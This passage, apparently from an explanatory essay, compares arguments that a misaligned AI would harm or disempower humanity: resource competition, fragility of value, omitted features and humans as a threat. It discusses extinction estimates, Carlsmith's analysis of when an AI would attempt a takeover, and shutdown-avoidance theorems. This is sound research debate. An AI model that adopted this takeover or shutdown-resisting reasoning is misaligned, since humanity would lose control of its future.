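This is *Ricardo's law of comparative advantage*. It proves that two countries can do better by trading than by working alone, but not that trading is better for either one than taking over the other. MIRI argues that the law stops protecting the weaker side when the stronger side would gain more by overpowering it than by trading with it. For example, people once depended on horses, but after inventing cars they turned many of the surplus horses into glue.

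Yudkowsky adds that having something a rich buyer wants isn't enough to get a high price for it. Even if a cookie is worth over $77 to a billionaire, you can't sell him yours for $77 when he can buy one for less somewhere else. Similarly, human work might be useful to an AI and still not earn enough to pay for the land, food and sunlight that people need, because machines could do the work for less.

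However, an AI might spare people because other beings would reward it for doing so. An AI spreading through space could meet aliens who cared about humanity's fate. It might also suspect that it was living in a simulation whose creators would reward kindness. Some writers extend this to *acausal trade*, in which parties who can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. According to *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, even a misaligned superintelligence could have selfish reasons to preserve humanity if it thought there was a non-negligible chance of future observers like these.

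An AI's outside buyers are hard to rely on because nobody knows what they would want. Another of Greenblatt's critics compared the situation to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet, which is much less persuasive when there are many possible gods with different demands. Some aliens might pay for humans to be free and have a whole star system to live in. Others might prefer an unchanging copy of humanity in storage, or a zoo. If an AI didn't yet know who the buyers were, it might keep digital copies of people because it could sell those to more buyers. Greenblatt would still be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered about as bad as death.

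### Estimates of how many people would die

In a 2025 essay, Greenblatt gives rough odds for these considerations. He thinks it about 85% likely that AIs in control of the world would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from concern for them or from trade. He also thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 70% chance that such a motive exists and is enough to keep people alive.

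He guesses that if AIs take over, there is about a 15% chance of human extinction from industrial expansion, 5% from the takeover itself and 4% from AIs that want people dead or drastically altered. The 15% covers AIs dismantling the biosphere for materials as well as waste heat. When he includes disasters that leave some survivors, he expects about half of all people to die.

He calls the essay "low-effort notes" and has changed his estimates more than once. In the debate on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about 20%. After the 2025 essay, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25% to 35%. By then, he thought it only about 35% likely that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend even a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people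 alive.

Yudkowsky and Soares still consider it overwhelmingly more likely that everyone would die. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page on their book's website, they explain that the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't express complete certainty. They mean it as someone might shout "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend. Even if humanity survived but was confined to a billionth of the universe, they would consider that a tragedy, because people could have filled the rest with love and laughter.

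Greenblatt likewise doubts that it should matter much in practice whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90%, since humanity would lose control of its future either way. But one commenter on Soares's post argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so it would be deceptive to tell them that they will almost certainly die if that isn't true. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, because he does expect them to die.

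## How do the arguments compare, and are they independent?

Someone who rejects the resource-competition argument may still think most AI objectives are bad for humans, because other arguments lead to much the same conclusion. These arguments add more support if they rest on different assumptions.

| Argument | Weighting over objectives | Optimisation pressure needed | Harm predicted | Strongest objection |
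|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource competition | Most objectives benefit from more resources and give people little weight | Enough to overpower humanity | Death or loss of control | Sparing people would cost a powerful AI almost nothing |
| Complexity of value | Simpler objectives are likelier | None | None by itself | A trained AI can refer to a concept of human values it already has |
| Fragility of value | Near misses greatly outnumber exact matches | Extreme | Loss of most of the future's value | Trained systems make small errors and rarely lack a whole value |
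| Information needed for a safe objective | The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws | Enough to find the best plan | Value below a safety threshold | A judgement about one outcome usually applies to similar ones |
| Omitted features | Most objectives leave out something people value | Enough to reach the highest score | Omitted features fall to their minimum | Learned objectives may omit nothing essential |
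| Wrong scores or weights | None, because the theorems prove only that bad objectives exist | Unlimited | The worst state, or the worst point on the Pareto frontier | Such objectives may be very unlikely |
| Humans as a threat | People would oppose most objectives | Enough to plan against people | Loss of control, perhaps death | An AI that could win safely has little to fear from people |
| Side effects | Most objectives call for vast industry and ignore human welfare | Enough to build it quickly on Earth | An uninhabitable Earth | A short delay would spare people |
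| Objectives about people | Training favours objectives that concern people | High | Suffering, or survival on terms people would reject | Nobody knows how often a near miss has these results |

The weightings are the least secure part of the table, because claims about what most objectives favour depend on how someone describes the options. Thorstad illustrates this with a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorem covers any assignment of rewards to the states an AI could reach, and all the ways of shuffling those rewards among the states. Being switched off is a single state with no way out, so it leaves the AI fewer options than staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that at least as many shuffles favour staying on as favour switching off.

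Thorstad replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the AI does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The AI can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that shuffles tend to favour going there, so developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A defender might reply that a sophisticated AI would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it relies on assumptions about what real AI systems value rather than on counting shuffles.

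### Complexity and fragility are two halves of one argument

The complexity of value makes an objective that matches human values rare, and the fragility of value makes a mismatch harmful. Neither argument alone shows that a mismatch is both likely and harmful.

The argument works only if human values are hard to get exactly right and a small error ruins the outcome. A long password meets both conditions, because it is hard to guess and useless if one character is wrong. Many things meet only one. A light switch in the wrong position leaves you in the dark, but the right position is easy to find. A painter's copy of a cloud will never match it exactly, but the differences don't matter.

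Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that human values are complex enough to make a match rare and a 50% chance that they are fragile. If these claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 30%. If you mistakenly treated each claim as sufficient on its own to establish the conclusion, you would put the chance that at least one is true at 80%.

The two judgements may not be independent, because some evidence bears on both. The more separate things people value, the longer the description of their values, and the more ways there are for an omission to ruin the future. But having many values could also make people easier to please, if each one adds something worthwhile even when others are missing.

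The calculation of how much information a safe objective needs combines the arguments from complexity and fragility. In Marklund and colleagues' model, safe outcomes are rare, which resembles complexity, and pursuing an unrelated objective leads to almost nothing of value, which resembles fragility. The calculation is therefore not a wholly new argument for someone who already accepts the other two.

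### Is the omitted-features argument about resources too?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe their model as a "resource constrained world", and Neth interprets the model's budget as a limit on resources. If every feature could rise without lowering another, an AI would have no reason to lower the ones its objective omits. In this respect, the model generalises the last two steps of the resource-competition argument, in which the AI takes resources that humans depend on.

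The model leaves out the earlier steps, in which the AI tries to acquire more resources. Its budget is fixed, and the AI only reallocates it. The budget also need not be matter, energy or control. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a system that recommends online content, it represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. That system could do harm without seeking power.

The omitted-features argument could succeed even if AI systems had no tendency to seek power. But it would fail, along with the resource-competition argument, if what people value didn't compete with the AI's objective. The same is true of the argument about objectives that include every feature but weight some wrongly, since Cross and colleagues find that the harm these objectives do depends heavily on which combinations of features are possible.

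Wrong scores could be disastrous even in a world with no scarcity. In Cross and colleagues' railway example, the agent causes a crash because it gives that arrangement the highest score, not because the crash would save track, time or electricity.

### Dropping one assumption at a time

If an AI could get everything it wanted without touching anything people need, the arguments from resource competition, omitted features and wrong weights would all fail. The AI could still see people as a threat, give a disaster the highest score by mistake, or want people to live in conditions they would hate. Side effects could get worse, because an AI with abundant energy could build more industry.

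Resources that are plentiful but limited give people less protection. Suppose the budget in Neth's example of happiness and beauty is 2,000 instead of 20. An AI that maximises happiness alone would still reduce beauty from 3 to 0, although it would gain only 0.005 units of happiness by doing so, instead of 0.66. But an AI that also values beauty would now keep all three units, rather than give them all up, if it valued a unit of beauty at more than about 0.17% of a unit of happiness. With the original budget, the threshold was 22%. Plentiful resources therefore help people a great deal if an AI cares slightly about people, but not if it is indifferent to them.

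An AI that is easily satisfied might stop before it did any harm. With the original budget and a starting point of 3 units each, an AI content with 3.5 units of happiness would never need to reduce beauty. The arguments from resource competition, omitted features and side effects would lose most of their force. Companies might even prefer such systems. AI Impacts gives the example of horses, which pursue goals only weakly and are probably worth much more than they would be if they zealously pursued one outcome.

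The threat argument is harder to avoid in this way, because an AI with modest aims might still want to stop people from undoing its work. Wrong scores can also remain dangerous. If the railway agent accepted any arrangement it scored above 0.95, it would still cause the crash, because it scores no other arrangement that highly.

Learning values from human data weakens more of the arguments. A system trained on human writing may already have the concepts it needs, and its objective may include everything essential. If it also comes to care about people, it has less reason to take their resources, attack them or poison their surroundings.

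Thorstad tested this idea informally on GPT-4o. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, as the AI does in one of Russell's thought experiments. Its answer was no, because the goal would be to save lives and end suffering. This shows that the model did not interpret the goal literally, but it is weaker evidence of what a much more powerful system would do.

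Some of the arguments still apply if AI systems learn their values from people. An AI that learns from people's choices can still mistake means for ends, and strong optimisation can magnify any remaining errors. Marklund and colleagues' calculation also covers learned objectives, although human writing may supply much of the information required. Learning from people also makes objectives about people more likely, and increases the danger that an AI will want people to exist in the wrong condition.

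The last assumption to drop is that a single AI dominates the world. AI Impacts describes two ways in which AI systems with bad goals could take control of the future. One system might quickly destroy humanity because people threatened its plans. This would require either a very large lead over humanity or destructive technology that a slightly superhuman mind could use. Or many systems might gradually gain power and resources because they were better than people at getting them. Without a dominant AI, the threat argument is weaker, since other systems might punish an attack, but resource competition could still happen gradually.

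Having many AI systems with different objectives might also protect some of the things that any one objective omits. In Neth's comparison with bargaining, more features would then have a representative, but a feature that no system valued would still get nothing. A million copies of one model would all omit the same things.

AI Impacts also suggests that incentives could keep AIs in check even if their values varied more widely than human values do. An AI with fairly bad values might behave well if laws and customers rewarded it for doing so. This would last only while people, or AI systems that cared about them, had enough power to maintain the incentives.

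### The gap between slight and catastrophic misalignment

Thorstad argues in his June 2026 paper that an AI would need a large error in its values to disempower humanity. In his example, an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but not in a worrying way. He describes two errors that might be large enough. With *catastrophic underweighting*, an AI considers some kinds of human disempowerment much less bad than it should. With *rapid swamping*, it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowerment.

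The wrong goals that AI systems have learned so far are much less serious. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys as a goal in themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to cut down trees as fast as possible and then deforested unfamiliar environments. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer and less varied as systems become more capable and learn from a wider range of situations.

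The tea example can also show how small errors add up. Suppose an AI considers human disempowerment as bad as a trillion missed cups of tea. If taking control would let it make eight billion people drink one extra cup a day, the tea would outweigh the disempowerment after 125 days. Thorstad could reply that an AI willing to make this trade was never only slightly misaligned. The calculation also assumes the AI values every cup equally. If it valued each additional cup less than the last, their total value might never outweigh the disempowerment.

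The resource-competition and threat arguments explain why an AI that gives people too little weight might harm them, but not why an AI would give them too little weight. The complexity of value is a reason to expect some error in an AI's objectives, but not a reason to expect a large error.

Other arguments try to explain how a seemingly small error could have a very large effect. According to the fragility thesis, strong optimisation magnifies small differences in values. The omitted-features argument describes an extreme case of underweighting, in which the objective gives something no weight. If an agent mistakes means for ends, an error equal to about 1% of the largest reward can lead to the worst possible result. Each argument applies only under its own conditions, and none shows that training will usually meet them.

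In experiments, training models on insecure code made them praise Nazis. This is more direct evidence that a narrow flaw can have broad effects, though most of the models' answers remained acceptable. AI Impacts says that some degree of divergence from ideal values would probably be catastrophic, but leaves open whether an AI trained to match a person's values is likely to diverge from them by about that much.

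### Why a takeover would be bad, and why an AI would attempt one

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways the fragility of value can support the case for AI risk. It can explain why a takeover would be *bad*, because an AI with slightly wrong values would create a future that people would consider nearly worthless. It can also explain why an AI would *attempt* a takeover, because the AI might consider a future run by people nearly worthless.

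Fragility matters most to the AI's decision when a takeover might fail. An AI that can get nearly everything it wants by cooperating has little reason to take that risk. But if its values are fragile, it might score a future run by people at only 0.01, compared with 1 for a successful takeover and 0 for a failed one. It would then prefer to attempt a takeover if the chance of success were above 1%.

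The AI might also need allies. If it had to share the universe equally with nine of them and valued its tenth at 0.1, it would need more than a 10% chance of success. People could make an attempt less attractive by credibly promising the AI part of the future. If the promise raised the score of a future run by people to 0.2, an AI acting alone would need more than a 20% chance. Carlsmith suggests that sharing power in this way could make conflict less likely even if value is fragile.

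If a takeover is almost certain to succeed, the AI's decision whether to attempt it depends much less on fragility. Carlsmith notes that even a very virtuous AI might have a reason to take over in that case, unless it objected to takeovers as such. Fragility would then mainly affect what the AI did with its power.

If fragility is a reason a takeover would be bad, another argument, such as resource competition or the threat from humans, has to explain how the AI gains control. Fragility then complements those arguments. If fragility is instead a reason for the AI to attempt a takeover, it strengthens the threat argument, because the AI has more to lose if people stay in charge. Evidence against fragility would then weaken the threat argument too.

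### How much do several arguments add?

Suppose each of three arguments has a 0.3 probability of succeeding, meaning that its premises are true and the harm would follow. If the arguments are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.7³, or about 0.34, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.66.

Now suppose that all three arguments need the same premise, which has a probability of 0.5, and that each succeeds with a probability of 0.6 if the premise is true. Each argument still has a 0.3 probability of succeeding, but the probability that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 0.47.

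The difference grows with the number of arguments. With ten arguments of this strength, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.97 if they are independent, but it can't exceed 0.5 for any number of arguments that share the premise. If one argument is refuted, the others keep their probability of 0.3 if they are independent, but each falls to about 0.17 if they share the premise, because the failure of one is evidence that the premise is false.

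The arguments in the table share premises. All except the argument from the complexity of value depend on the AI pursuing its objective strongly, and most also depend on it having enough power to override people. If AI systems stayed weak, or developers kept strict limits on optimisation, most of the arguments would fail together. The arguments from resource competition, threats and side effects also depend on the AI caring too little about people. A training method that reliably produced even moderate concern for people would weaken all three.

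The arguments also predict different harms. If one predicts extinction, another the loss of human control, and a third a disappointing future, 0.66 is the probability that at least one of these happens. Someone worried only about extinction would count only the arguments that predict it.

Dependence between arguments can also raise the probability that at least one succeeds. If three arguments each had a probability of 0.3 and no two could succeed together, the probability that one succeeded would be 0.9. The threat argument is most persuasive while people can still stop the AI, whereas the side-effect argument assumes an AI that nobody can stop from building on a huge scale. But both could succeed, since an AI might attack people while they could still stop it and later make Earth uninhabitable for the survivors.
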